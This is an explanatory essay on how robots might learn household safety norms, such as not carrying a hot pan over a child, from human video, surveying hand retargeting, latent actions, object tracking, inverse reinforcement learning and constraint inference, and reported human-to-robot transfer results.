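If people readily turn useless acts into norms, their communities will accumulate rules that protect nobody. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2019) argues that such "silly rules" can help a group sustain its important ones.

Suppose a household forbids carrying hot pans over people and also requires cups to hang with their handles to the left. A newcomer might wait months to see anyone break the pan rule. But people hang up cups every day, and hanging one the wrong way does almost no harm, so the newcomer can soon learn safely whether people correct one another. If they do, the newcomer can expect them to enforce the pan rule too, and has more reason to follow it and rely on others to do so.

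In the researchers' simulations, silly rules made groups more stable when members began to doubt that others would enforce the group's rules, as long as enough members actually enforced them. When too few did, members of groups with silly rules discovered this sooner and left.

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster et al., 2022) found a related benefit in simulated agents that learned to gather berries through reinforcement learning. One kind of berry was poisonous, but its effects came so late that agents struggled to connect them with eating it. They learned to avoid the berry better when other agents punished anyone who ate it. They did better still when eating a harmless berry was also taboo, because this gave them more practice at enforcing rules, and learning to comply depended on others having learned to enforce.

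These simulations show that pointless rules can help under certain conditions, but not that they help human groups. The researchers rewarded Köster's agents for punishing offenders, so the result doesn't explain why anyone would start to enforce a rule. The argument also assumes that the same people enforce both kinds of rule. If the household enforces its rules about cups but not its rules about pans, the newcomer will draw the wrong conclusion. Each extra rule also takes some effort to follow, and hundreds of them would take up much of the household's time.

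The argument also does not explain why an individual child copies a useless step, since a benefit to the group need not be the child's motive. But it does give a learner a reason to keep some rules that seem pointless, because people may use them to judge whether someone follows rules at all.

### From copying to holding a norm

A child who walks around even an empty chair has copied only the form of the soup-carrier's behaviour. To hold the norm, the child would also need to know when it applies, and children show some of this knowledge. Hoehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which performing the useless step destroyed something the experimenter valued. Children copied the step less often, and their objections to the puppet changed too, so they could set aside a convention to follow the more important rule against harming others.

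Holding the norm also means treating violations of it as wrong, including other people's. A machine could do this functionally without feeling indignation. To test for it, an experimenter could show a robot a recording of another arm passing a hot pan over a child and check whether the robot flags an error. Or the experimenter could nudge the robot's own arm towards the child and check whether the robot steers away.

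Videos of people doing household tasks well may give a robot little help in learning norms. The children in these experiments saw a puppet leave out a step, and the newcomer saw people correct each other about cups. But someone who carries soup carefully never carries it over a child, so the video doesn't show anyone breaking the norm or objecting when it is broken.

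## What does a robot's training keep from a human video?

A video of someone carrying soup contains no robot actions, so a developer can't use it directly for behaviour cloning. The developer first has to turn something in the video into a target that a policy can learn to predict, or into a reward that it can be trained to maximise. Six ways of doing this are common, and many systems combine several. Each keeps different information from the video.

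### Copying the hands

The most direct method treats the person's hands as if they were the robot's. Software estimates the 3D positions of the finger joints in each frame and converts them into a pose for the robot's hand or gripper, a step called retargeting. The policy then learns to predict those poses by behaviour cloning.

In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence used video from cameras worn on people's heads. They computed one pose per hand from the palm, middle finger and ring finger, with three numbers for position and three for orientation. The policy had to predict how this pose would change from the current one, for example ten centimetres forward and slightly to the left. Such a change can describe the motion of a human arm or of a robot arm mounted at a different height.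 If T₀ is the current pose and Tₖ the pose k steps later, the target is T₀⁻¹Tₖ, the motion from the first pose to the second.

These numbers locate the hand relative to where it was a moment ago, and contain nothing about the child or the table. The policy can connect its movements to the child only through the accompanying camera image. The numbers do include the detour, because Kareer and colleagues used the head camera's path to estimate how a mobile robot's base should travel. Open-HumanWAM's sixteen-number format would have omitted the detour because it leaves out walking. Some collections contain few such trips. All 194 tasks in *EgoDex*, for instance, take place on a tabletop.

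Grip is harder to recover. Kareer and colleagues left it out of the human data because they found it hard to judge how open a hand is while it handles something, so the policy learned when to close its gripper from robot recordings alone. *EasyMimic* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) estimates grip from the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger. That may be enough for picking up a toy duck, one of its test tasks, but a hand on a pan handle looks much the same whether it holds loosely or firmly. *Hand-Object Interaction in the Age of Large Foundation Models* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) points out that closeness in an image can't establish contact, force or stability.

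This is the closest robot training comes to what psychologists call imitation, because the target is how the person moved. But some versions keep only a summary of the movement. *Tokens of Motion* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cuts hand paths into short segments and describes each with one of 16 codes for how the hand travels, one of 4 codes for how far it opens, and three numbers for its rotation. In training, this description only has to reproduce where the hand ended up relative to where it started. If the person swings the pan in an arc past the child within a single segment, the codes don't have to record the arc.

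### Codes for what changes between frames

Hand tracking fails on a lot of ordinary video because the hands are blurred or half hidden. *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (Ye, Jang and colleagues, 2024) introduced LAPA, a method that doesn't need hand tracking.

1. An encoder looks at two frames a short time apart and compresses the difference into a few codes from a fixed vocabulary. A decoder receives the earlier frame and the codes, and tries to redraw the later frame. Because the two train together, the codes come to carry whatever the decoder needs to know about the change. These codes are the latent actions.
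2. The encoder labels the whole video collection with codes. A model already trained on images and text then learns to predict the code from the current frame and a description of the task. This is behaviour cloning, with codes in place of actions.
3. The researchers replace the model's output layer and train it further on a small set of robot recordings, so that it produces real arm movements.

The codes carry movement. In *DreamX* (2026), a recent model of this type, setting the codes to zero removed most of the motion from the reconstructed video but left the scene much the same.

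But the codes also carry changes that the person didn't cause. If the child turns her head between the two frames, the decoder has to redraw the head in its new position, which it can get only from the codes. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version of the method and connects it to principal component analysis, a statistical technique that keeps the directions in which data vary most. So codes with limited room tend to record the largest visible changes, whatever caused them.

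Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, paired robot recordings with edited copies in which a different robot body made the same movements. They gave LAPA's encoder an early frame showing one robot and a later frame showing the other, then gave the decoder the first robot's frame and the resulting codes. If the codes had described only the movement, the decoder should have drawn the first robot in a new position. It drew something much closer to the second robot, so the codes must have contained part of the later picture.

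In first-person film, much of the change in the image comes from the camera's movement. Lee and colleagues note that codes learned from such film tend to capture this movement at the expense of physical changes in the scene. This is a nuisance for most purposes, but in the soup clip the camera moves because the person wearing it takes a detour around the chair. A LAPA-style code would probably record that detour as a swing of the view, and a method that removed camera motion would remove the detour too.

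*LAFP* (2026) describes several ways to clean up the codes. One uses the task description to play down irrelevant changes, and others add a few real action labels or measurements of how pixels move. These methods probably help a robot handle objects, but they could make it worse at learning norms. Lee and colleagues give the motion of other agents as a typical example of noise, and their analysis assumes that the demonstrator's actions don't depend on noise. The soup-carrier's route does depend on the child, so the child wouldn't count as noise under their formal definition. But a training method that suppresses bystanders' movements does so whether or not those movements affect the demonstrator's actions.

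Codes learned from images tend to capture where a hand goes but not how its fingers handle an object. To capture the handling, *GALA* (2026) represents each hand as 1,024 points in 3D, measured from the wrist, and learns a second set of codes for how this shape changes. These codes would better describe the grip on the pan handle, but not the route across the kitchen.

Latent actions mix imitation with emulation, because the model has to redraw a frame with both the arm and the object in the right place. But training still emphasizes reproducing each small change in order, and the latent action codes don't mark which change was the person's goal.

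### Following the object

Another approach is to copy what happened to the pan and let the robot work out what to do with its hands. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025) do this with only one video per task in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*. They track the object's position and orientation throughout the video, then train the robot by reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of the scene. The reward at each moment is exp(−αd), where d is the total distance between reference points on the object and their positions in the video at that moment, and α sets how sharply the reward falls with distance. The reward is 1 if the object is exactly on its recorded path and approaches 0 as it strays.

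Training uses a single pose of the person's hand, taken just before the object starts to move, to set where the robot's hand starts. After that, the robot is free to move in whatever way suits its own body. In one task, the person lifted the edge of a plate with the little and ring fingers. The robot, whose hand was much larger, learned to tip the plate up with its ring finger and grip it between two other fingers. Adding a reward for following the human hand throughout did not substantially improve the results.

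This is unusually detailed emulation, because the reward covers the object's whole path. Training would keep the pan's detour but none of the person's steps. Lum and colleagues also tried rewarding only the object's final position, or a direct line to it. In one task, a plate lay flat and was too large to grasp, so the person in the video first tipped it up against a wall. Robots trained on the full path learned to do the same, while those with the simpler rewards tried to move the plate straight to its destination and got stuck. The detour was physically necessary in that task, but soup can be carried straight to the table, so a robot rewarded only for the pan's final position would have no reason to go around the child.

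A robot that copies the pan's path has the same weakness as one that copies the movement. If a child were on the far side of the table, the robot would still carry the pan over the child.

*Do as I Do* extends the approach to ordinary internet video. Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the hand and the object in 3D, then search for robot commands that reproduce their motion, without using RL. The search tests many slightly different command sequences in a simulator and moves towards those that track the recording best. The resulting robot movements can serve as training data.

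Paliwal and colleagues took 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection already filtered for hands touching objects, and only 83 passed their checks. For norms, though, the bigger loss is in the clips that pass. The method reconstructs only the hand and one object, so the chair, the table and the child all disappear. The researchers acknowledge that it can't take obstacles into account, and that people also express their intentions through how their hands relate to the scene. Lum and colleagues do scan the surroundings, but only as fixed objects, so their method would treat a child as a fixed object too.

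With the person removed, what remains is much like a ghost display, in which the pan rises from the stove, curves through the air and settles on the table by itself. A robot that trains on the full path resembles the two-year-olds who matched the direction of the self-moving door, but only because researchers wrote the path into its reward, whereas the children had to decide for themselves whether to copy the direction.

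*LUCID* (Gupta, Shi and Yuan, 2026) trains one model on about 20,000 human clips per task to predict, from the current view, how the object will move over the next second and roughly where the palm will be. The model keeps updating its prediction as the scene changes, so the robot isn't tied to one recorded path. A separate controller learns to carry out such predictions in simulation, using computer-generated objects and random paths. If enough of the clips showed pans curving away from people, the first model could learn to predict the curve wherever the people were, and the norm would have some chance of surviving as a pattern in the data.

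Gupta and colleagues' image editing might work against this. They heavily alter the human pixels in the training images so that the model doesn't rely on how the demonstrator's hands look. If the software that finds those pixels also picked out bystanders, it would obscure the child too.

### Scoring progress

A developer can also derive the reward from video. XIRL, a method from 2021, trains a network on videos of different bodies performing the same task. The network learns to treat frames from the same stage of the task as similar, whatever body appears in them. The reward then depends on how close the robot's current view is to the finished task, and RL finds movements that complete it. Lum and colleagues, who wrote their reward by hand, say that inferring one from human video typically takes about a hundred demonstrations.

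This is close to pure emulation. A person halfway around the chair is also about halfway to the table, so the network learns to count that view as progress. A robot that carried the pan over the child's head would also get closer to the table, and would probably reach it sooner. Its reward would drop only if the network happened to give a low score to a view that appeared in none of the videos, and nothing in the videos specifically trains it to do so. Inferring rewards from behaviour also has deeper limits.

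### Naming each step in words

Kareer and colleagues trained their policy on text as well as hand poses. Annotators watched the human videos and described what each arm was doing in every short step. A policy of this kind learns to produce a description of the next step, perhaps "carry the pan to the table", from the camera image and an overall command such as "serve lunch". It then uses that description as the instruction for its movements.

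Here a person has already named the goal in a label. If the robot later takes soup to a table in a new place, it may have learned from the video what carrying looks like, but the purpose came from the annotator. The label also leaves much of the task unspecified. When Kareer and colleagues used only the descriptions from the human data, not the movements, their robot sometimes responded to "pick up the spice bottle" by picking up a bottle that was already on the tray.

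Labels are probably the easiest place to put a norm into the training data. An annotator could write "carry the pan around the child", and the policy would learn to produce that sentence and act on it. But annotators asked to describe actions would probably leave out the detour. If Froese and Leavens are right that people overlook the details of an action when its purpose is obvious, many annotators wouldn't notice the detour.

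### Predicting the film as well as the actions

In the soup clip, the view swings around the chair, so a world action model that predicted a straight walk to the table would get both the coming frames and the actions wrong. This is the broadest of the six methods because its training target includes the whole visible scene, including the child.

A broad target doesn't guarantee that the model learns the important parts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, argue that a model can predict the next frames well just because they look like the current one, without learning much about what the hands are doing. They therefore pair videos of the same task, giving the model one person's demonstration and the opening frame of another person's, and train it to predict how the second continues. The people and kitchens usually differ,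 so the first demonstration is useful mainly for what it has in common with the second.

Researchers tested what the trained model took from the first demonstration by replacing it with others. The error in predicted actions rose from 0.0322 to 0.0335 when the replacement showed a similar movement from a different video collection, and to 0.0367 when it showed a different task. Only the second increase was statistically significant. The model therefore seems to depend more on what the demonstrator was doing than on where the recording came from.

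Park and colleagues want to keep the interaction with the object and drop each demonstrator's personal style, and a detour could count as either. Their software pairs three-second video clips by task and then by similarity of movement. It might match a walk around a child with a walk around an open dishwasher. The demonstrators in those clips follow similar paths for different reasons, so the pairing would reinforce the movement without teaching the model anything about people.

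The training also shifted the model's attention from edges and background, concentrating it on the working hand and the object. Attention maps are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but a robot that attends mainly to the pan could miss a child at the table because she is part of the background.

### What could survive

The last column of the table shows the most that each method could pass on to a robot under good conditions. Experiments are needed to tell whether a trained robot has learned it.

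| Method | What training predicts or rewards | What it loses | What could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand tracking and retargeting | The hand's next poses, relative to its current one | Contact and force, often grip, sometimes walking | The movement |
| Latent actions | Codes for the change between two frames | Fine finger movements, and the difference between what the person did and what merely happened | The movement, mixed with camera and background motion |
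| Following the object | The path of the object | Most of the hand's movement, and often the rest of the scene | The object's path and the goal at the end of it; with many varied clips, perhaps a norm |
| Learned progress score | Closeness to the finished task | The way the person got there | The goal |
| Written subtasks | Annotators' descriptions of each step | Whatever the annotators leave out | The goal; a norm if someone writes it down |
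| Video and actions together | Future frames and future actions | Anything the camera can't show | The movement and the goal; with many varied clips, perhaps a norm |

A norm that no one wrote down could survive training as a regularity, such as that pans tend to stay away from people. A policy that also receives camera images during hand-tracking or latent-action training could in principle learn the same regularity, but its training targets encourage this less.

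### Nobody labels the reason

None of these methods trains on a label for why the person did something, although some of their terms suggest otherwise. Gupta and colleagues use "intent" to mean the predicted motion of the object and palm. *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns a video of a human hand into a video of a robot doing the same job by separating the "task" from the body performing it. The task consists of a written goal, the motion of the hand and the path of the object. None of these includes the soup-carrier's reason for going around the chair, unless someone adds it to the written goal.

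In *Cross-Embodiment Causal Transfer from Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose keeping from human video the conditions on which an action's result depends. A bowl ends up in a drawer, for example, if the robot moves it with a secure grasp and the drawer is open. They reject keeping the full movement because it depends on the human body, and keeping only the goal because it leaves out what makes the action work. The conditions kept must be enough to ensure the result whatever the other conditions are, and changing them must be able to change the result.

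This is a sensible way to discard the incidental details of a human performance, and it resembles how the chimpanzees treated the clear box. It would also discard safety conventions, because the soup reaches the table whether or not the pan passes over the child. A developer could add "nobody under the pan" as a second required result, but the norm would then come from the developer, not the video. The human clips are labeled only with the type of action.

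Reasons would be hard to label after filming. An annotator who sees the person walk around a chair with a child in it can't be sure whether they were avoiding the child or just the chair. The person wearing the camera usually knows the reason and could say it while filming.

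## Can a goal or a norm be inferred from behaviour alone?

Even if nobody records why a person went around a chair, a learner might still work out the reason from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by looking for a reward that would explain the observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. The robot can then pursue the inferred reward with its own body, even in kitchens where the person's exact steps would be useless.

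Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought this problem into machine learning and described all the rewards for which a given behaviour is optimal. There are a great many, and the simplest is a constant. If every action earns zero, walking around the chair and pouring the soup on the floor are equally good, so no video can rule out a constant reward.

Ruling out constants still leaves many rewards that fit the same behaviour. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) shows that this is true even if the learner knows how people turn rewards into choices. Suppose a kitchen has 100 positions, with five possible actions in each. Specifying a reward for every action in every position takes 500 numbers. A complete record of how often the person takes each action supplies only 400 independent numbers, because the five probabilities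 in each position must add up to one. The other 100 can take any value. They correspond to how good it is to be in each position, counting everything that might happen afterwards. A person's choice to step to the left of the chair therefore doesn't show whether the step is attractive in itself or because of where it leads.

A robot may not need to infer a person's actual goal if it only has to behave like the person in the same setting. Skalse (2025), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an inferred reward can be useful for imitation without matching what the demonstrator wanted. But two rewards that produce the same behaviour in a person can produce different behaviour in a robot with longer arms.

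### Was the detour a mistake?

We have assumed so far that the person is good at getting what they want. But people make mistakes, and their goals are harder to infer if the learner doesn't know how often they make them or what kind they make. The person with the soup may have wanted the quickest route to the table and misjudged it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly that behaviour, so the behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

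The usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help. Several absurd explanations are very short once the program contains the behaviour itself:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfect at it.
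- The person wants the opposite of what they seem to want, and always chooses the worst way to get it.

On the last reading, the person carrying the soup is trying to scald the child but is very bad at it. Any sensible explanation has an inverted version like this, which only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner, so it is about as simple as the original. The sensible explanation is probably longer than the first two absurd ones, because it has to specify many human biases in detail.

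More footage would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer can predict the person perfectly in every situation. They conclude that a learner needs what they call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or what counts as a reasonable choice, and that observation can't supply these.

One objection is that this argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but they could equally propose an empty starting point and a single "law" that lists everything that ever happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics. The objection adds that showing the sensible explanation is complicated doesn't show that a shorter one exists. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that produces it might well contain the person's real goals and biases. I think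 this considerably weakens the case for the first two absurd explanations. It weakens the case for the inverted twin less, because the twin and the sensible explanation differ by a few symbols at most, and which is shorter may depend on the programming language.

In practice, the necessary assumptions may be easy to supply. Meltzoff's 18-month-olds treated the adult's slips as errors, so they must have brought some assumption to the task, though they didn't extend it to the mechanical pincers. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers whether a few labelled examples of biases and preferences might be enough for a machine to start making sense of psychology papers, fiction and everything else people have written about their motives. Alternatively, preferences and biases may be too tangled for a few examples to separate, and the machine would treat the writing as more behaviour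 to predict. VLAs start from models trained on a great deal of such writing, but this alone doesn't show which possibility is right.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. A parent in a hurry might reach over the child but still object when a guest does the same. The objection would be evidence that the parent's shortcut was a lapse. Similarly, the children's protests at the puppet showed something that their copying did not.

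A learner can reasonably assume that people are competent at most household tasks. An adult who carries soup to the table every evening probably knows the shortest way there. The argument about planning errors matters more for choices that people find difficult. For the detour, it mainly shows that a learner has to assume some competence before it can infer anything.

### Putting a probability on a path

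A common assumption is that people usually choose well but not always. The maximum-entropy model makes this exact:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Here R(path) is the total reward of a path, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths the person could take, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The person is more likely to take a path with a higher reward, but sometimes takes a worse one.

Suppose the person with the soup has two options. Reaching over the child takes little effort and is worth −1. Going around takes more and is worth −2. If effort is all that matters, the probability of going around is

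exp(−2) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.27

so people would take the detour about 27% of the time.

Occasional worse choices are useful to the learner because, under this model, the proportion of detours shows how much better the best path is. Someone who always took the best path would reveal only which path was better. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that more systematic errors can also make behaviour more informative about the underlying reward, provided that the learner has a precise model of them. Even a learner given only the type of error did significantly better than one that treated every error as random noise.

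### A norm as a set of forbidden paths

If people go around the child far more often than the effort involved would explain, something else must be keeping them from reaching over. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) treats such a restriction as a set of forbidden positions, actions or features of a situation. Any path that includes one of them has probability zero. The remaining paths keep their rewards, but the normalising constant Z is now a sum over fewer paths, so each remaining path becomes more likely.

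In the soup example, if there is no norm, the probability of ten detours in a row is 0.27¹⁰, or about 0.000002. If a norm forbids passing the pan over the child, going around is the only option, so the probability of ten detours is 1. The footage is therefore about half a million times more probable if the norm exists. Someone who initially gave the norm odds of one in a thousand would now be almost certain of it.

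Of the many possible restrictions, this method chooses the one that rules out the paths with the highest total probability while still allowing every path that somebody took. The learner therefore looks for attractive routes that people never use.

Scobee and Sastry tried this with 16 volunteers walking across a room. They first inferred which paths people prefer from how they crossed the empty floor, then put an obstacle in the middle and recorded people going around it. The algorithm divided the floor into one-foot squares and correctly marked the centre as blocked, but it also marked three squares that were free.

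The method can detect a norm only if breaking it would be tempting. In a simulation on a nine-by-nine grid, the algorithm didn't find a rule against moving diagonally up and to the left, because the agents were heading for the bottom right-hand corner and would almost never have made that move anyway. Similarly, no amount of kitchen video would reveal a norm against throwing pans of soup across the room. This hardly matters when another person is learning from the video, because they wouldn't be tempted to throw the pan either, but throwing might be an efficient way for a robot with a strong, accurate arm to move it.

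The method can also forbid too much, because the restriction that best fits any set of videos is a ban on everything that isn't in them. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one small restriction at a time and stop when the next would barely improve the fit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same idea as a trade-off between explaining the demonstrations and keeping the set of restrictions small. Researchers have to judge where to set the balance. When Scobee and Sastry used fewer than ten simulated demonstrations and a very lenient stopping rule, the predictions matched the demonstrations closely, but many of the inferred restrictions were false.

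Finally, the method requires every demonstration to obey the norm. If one parent in 100,000 hours of video passes a pan over a child, a complete ban has probability zero, even if thousands of others went around. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this and suggest relaxing the requirement. One way would be to replace the ban with a large penalty, but behaviour alone can't distinguish a penalty from anything else a person prefers to avoid.

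### When short arms look like a norm

The half-million-to-one result relied on reaching over being easy. Suppose instead that the person's arms are a little too short, so that reaching over means leaning out with a heavy pan at full stretch. This option is now worth −6. With no norm at all, the probability of going around rises to

exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−6)) ≈ 0.98

and ten detours in a row have probability 0.83. A norm still raises that to 1, but the footage is now only 1.2 times as probable with the norm as without it. A learner would need to see about 165 detours, without a single exception, before the norm explained them twenty times better. If the person couldn't reach across at all, no number of detours would help.

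If the norm is a strong reluctance rather than an absolute ban, video cannot distinguish the two explanations. Reaching over might carry a penalty of 1 for effort and 5 for reluctance to endanger the child, or a penalty of 6 for effort alone. The total penalty is 6 either way, so any given video is equally probable under both explanations.

The two explanations have very different consequences for a robot. Suppose its arms are long enough to reach across with an effort of 1. If the learner attributes the detours to the limits of human arms, the robot has no reason to make them. Under the same model it would carry the pan over the child 73% of the time, and a robot that always chose the best-scoring path would do so every time. If the learner attributes the detours to reluctance, reaching over still counts as 6 and the robot almost always goes around.

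Scobee and Sastry's method doesn't try to distinguish norms from physical limits. In their example of a car, it treats the legal speed limit and the engine's limited power alike, as constraints. That is fine for predicting the same car, but for a more powerful car, the engine constraint should be dropped and the speed limit kept. The obstacle in their walking experiment was physical, so the experiment shows that the method can detect a restriction, but not that it can recognise a norm.

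To transfer behaviour to a different body, Howard, Mitrovic and Vijayakumar (2010) inferred the objective behind observed behaviour, such as human movement, and then optimised a robot's own movements for that objective, using very different actuators. A robot programmed this way would still make the detour only if the inferred objective included the child's safety.

Conversely, a demonstrator who shares the copier's goals can still be unsafe to copy if their body can do different things. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas, 2023) found that adults playing an online game preferred to copy agents whose rewards resembled their own. When players couldn't see where the prizes were, 63 of 72 followed the agent that shared their preferences. However, the researchers also point out that a stranger may be able to cross deep water that the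 copier can't.

### Changing the scene or the person

The most useful extra footage would show the same person carrying soup past the same chair when it is empty. A norm about people wouldn't apply then, but short arms would still be a reason to detour. The table gives the probability of ten detours in a row, assuming the norm is an absolute ban.

| What is true of the person | Child in the chair | Empty chair |
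|---|---|---|
| Can reach over easily, has no norm | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Can reach over easily, has the norm | 1 | 0.000002 |
| Arms too short, has no norm | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Arms too short, has the norm | 1 | 0.83 |

Someone who goes around the child but regularly reaches over the empty chair almost certainly has a norm, or at least a strong reluctance. Scobee and Sastry's walking experiment made a similar comparison by measuring people's walking preferences on an empty floor before adding the obstacle. A developer with a large collection of video could look for such pairs of scenes, although the two kitchens would rarely match so closely.

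If the person goes around the empty chair as well, the last two rows apply and the learner can barely detect the norm. It then needs to see someone tall enough to reach easily over the child go around anyway, which is evidence that a short person can't provide. Including people of different heights in a dataset is therefore useful, but only if the learner can estimate how far each of them can reach. If it assumes that everyone has an average reach, it will misinterpret the movements of both tall and short people.

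Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two agents have the same reward but their actions have sufficiently different effects, or if they differ suitably in how much they value the future, their combined behaviour determines the reward up to an added constant. Actions can have different effects because the agents' bodies differ. For example, the same reaching movement might get a tall person's pan to the table but leave a short person's pan hanging over the chair. But if reaching also hurts one person's back and not the other's, their rewards differ and the theorem no longer applies.

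This result is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that more environments don't solve the problem. Cao and colleagues assume that the learner already knows the agents' planner, meaning how they turn rewards into choices, while Armstrong and Mindermann leave it open. Extra scenes and bodies are very informative under that assumption, but without it the learner can always attribute the behaviour to a different planner.

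Skalse argues that no realistic model of human choice will be completely right, so it is important to know which errors do the most damage. He describes work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan showing that a mistake about which options a person had can sometimes make the inference catastrophically wrong. In the soup example, a learner that makes this kind of mistake by thinking the person could have reached over, when they couldn't, will infer a norm that doesn't exist, while the opposite mistake will lead it to miss a real one.

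Ruling out short arms still leaves open what the norm is about. Ten detours around a child in a chair fit "never over a person", "never over a child" and "never over an occupied chair" equally well. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot task with a similar norm, which is to hold a cup upright and never move it above electronics. The system learns its costs from demonstrations using about 95 features, including distances to objects and whether an object is electronic. Because someone had already included that last feature, the system could in principle tell a laptop from a book. A robot in the kitchen would need equally useful features for people, and footage in which the chair holds an adult, a cat or a pile of laundry.

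### Comparing the person's route with the alternatives

A learner that knows the demonstrator's costs can ask directly whether a detour was necessary. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *Rational imitation for robots*, built a system that does this, inspired partly by the infants who copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free. They compare the cost of what the demonstrator did with the cost of what the robot would have planned in the demonstrator's place:

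ΔE = |cost of observed route − cost of planned route| × S

The weight S represents how noticeable each part of the demonstration is, and Vanderelst and Winfield set it to 1 in their experiments. The planned route accounts for the demonstrator's physical constraints.

The robot first plans a route from the demonstrator's starting point to its destination. If this route is about as efficient as the observed one, the robot assumes that only the destination matters. If the difference in efficiency is too large, it adds the midpoint of the observed route as a subgoal and plans again, then adds points a quarter and three quarters of the way along, and so on until the difference falls below a threshold.

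Vanderelst and Winfield tested whether a robot could infer a goal from behaviour alone, using two small humanoid NAO robots, one of which watched the other cross an arena. They compared routes by length. When the demonstrator took a detour across open floor, the imitator copied it by passing through the detour's midpoint. When obstacles forced the detour, the imitator ignored it and went straight from its own starting point to the destination.

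In one version, the researchers programmed the demonstrator to take the detour whether or not the direct path was clear, and also put obstacles in the direct path. The imitator again ignored the detour. Similarly, the system would infer no norm from watching a person who would never pass a pan over a child but whose arms are too short to do so anyway. If the robot mistakenly planned as if the person's arms were as long as its own, it would find the detour unnecessary and copy it, so a more accurate model of the human body would make the robot less careful in this case.

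The midpoint is also a fixed spot on the floor, so if the child moves, the copied detour is no safer than a copied path.

Vanderelst and Winfield suggest that an imitator can only estimate how efficient someone else's behaviour is, so an apparently wasteful action may be better than it looks and is worth trying. They don't interpret an unexplained detour as a sign of a norm. Possible efficiency is a good reason to test an unfamiliar tool, but a robot that tried the detour around the child would find that it really was longer, and would then have a reason to drop it.

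In their second experiment, the imitator began with a roundabout route because its planner ignored part of the arena. After watching the demonstrator go straight across, it took the shorter route in all three trials. The formula uses the size of the difference in cost but not its direction, so the robot copies lower-cost routes as readily as higher-cost ones. If a robot that normally went around the child watched someone reach over the child, the same calculation could lead it to copy the shortcut.

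## What has human video been shown to teach robots?

Inferring goals from behaviour is hard in principle, but developers can train a robot on human video and see what it does. The most informative experiments show a behaviour only in the human video, not in the robot's own demonstrations. If the robot then does it, it probably learned it from people.

Kareer and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind at Physical Intelligence. They took π0.5, a vision-language-action model that the company had already trained on many tasks and several kinds of robot, and trained it further on equal parts human video of a task and teleoperated robot demonstrations of the most similar task. People wearing cameras recorded five hours of egg sorting and three hours of each of the other tasks.

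| Task | What only the human video showed | Score with robot data alone | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting three bottles on a spice rack | This particular kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | This particular bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Putting eggs in cartons | Sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The spice rack and dresser scores are the share of attempts in which everything ended up in its place. The table score is the share of nine items the robot put in the correct bin, and the egg score is sorting accuracy. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) describes performance as roughly doubling overall, which fits the spice rack and dresser results better than the other two.

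Each score comes from 20 to 40 attempts. If each dresser score came from 20 attempts, the result would be 5 successes against 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The spice-rack result is much harder to explain by chance.

### The robot needs to have learned from robots first

Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiments using the same human video with six starting models, ranging from one with no robot training to the full π0.5. Models with no robot training, or with only a quarter of the usual variety of scenes and tasks, did not improve with the video. Models trained on at least three-quarters of that variety improved a lot, and adding data from other kinds of robot to the pretraining helped further.

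The clearest example is egg sorting, which none of the robot data included. As pretraining became more varied, the robot's score soon stopped improving without human video but kept rising with it. The more varied robot data apparently made the model better at learning to sort from video of a person doing it.

The few hours of human video therefore account for only a small part of what the robot could do. It could already pick up an egg and place it in a carton. The researchers also recorded about seven and a half hours of table clearing on a different model of robot arm, and this data helped about as much as the human video. Demonstrations on the target robot helped more with table clearing, but human video did nearly as well on the eggs and the dresser.

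Other developers use far more human video and put it earlier in training. *HumanScale* (2026) compared two versions of a model on a two-armed robot. One version trained on human video first, and both then had identical robot training. On three tasks, including placing a cup on a coaster and sorting fruit and vegetables, the version trained on human video succeeded in 92.5% of attempts, and in 90.0% with unfamiliar objects. The other version succeeded in 40.0% of attempts, and in none with unfamiliar objects. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased the human video in four steps to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data fixed, and scores on real robots rose at every step.

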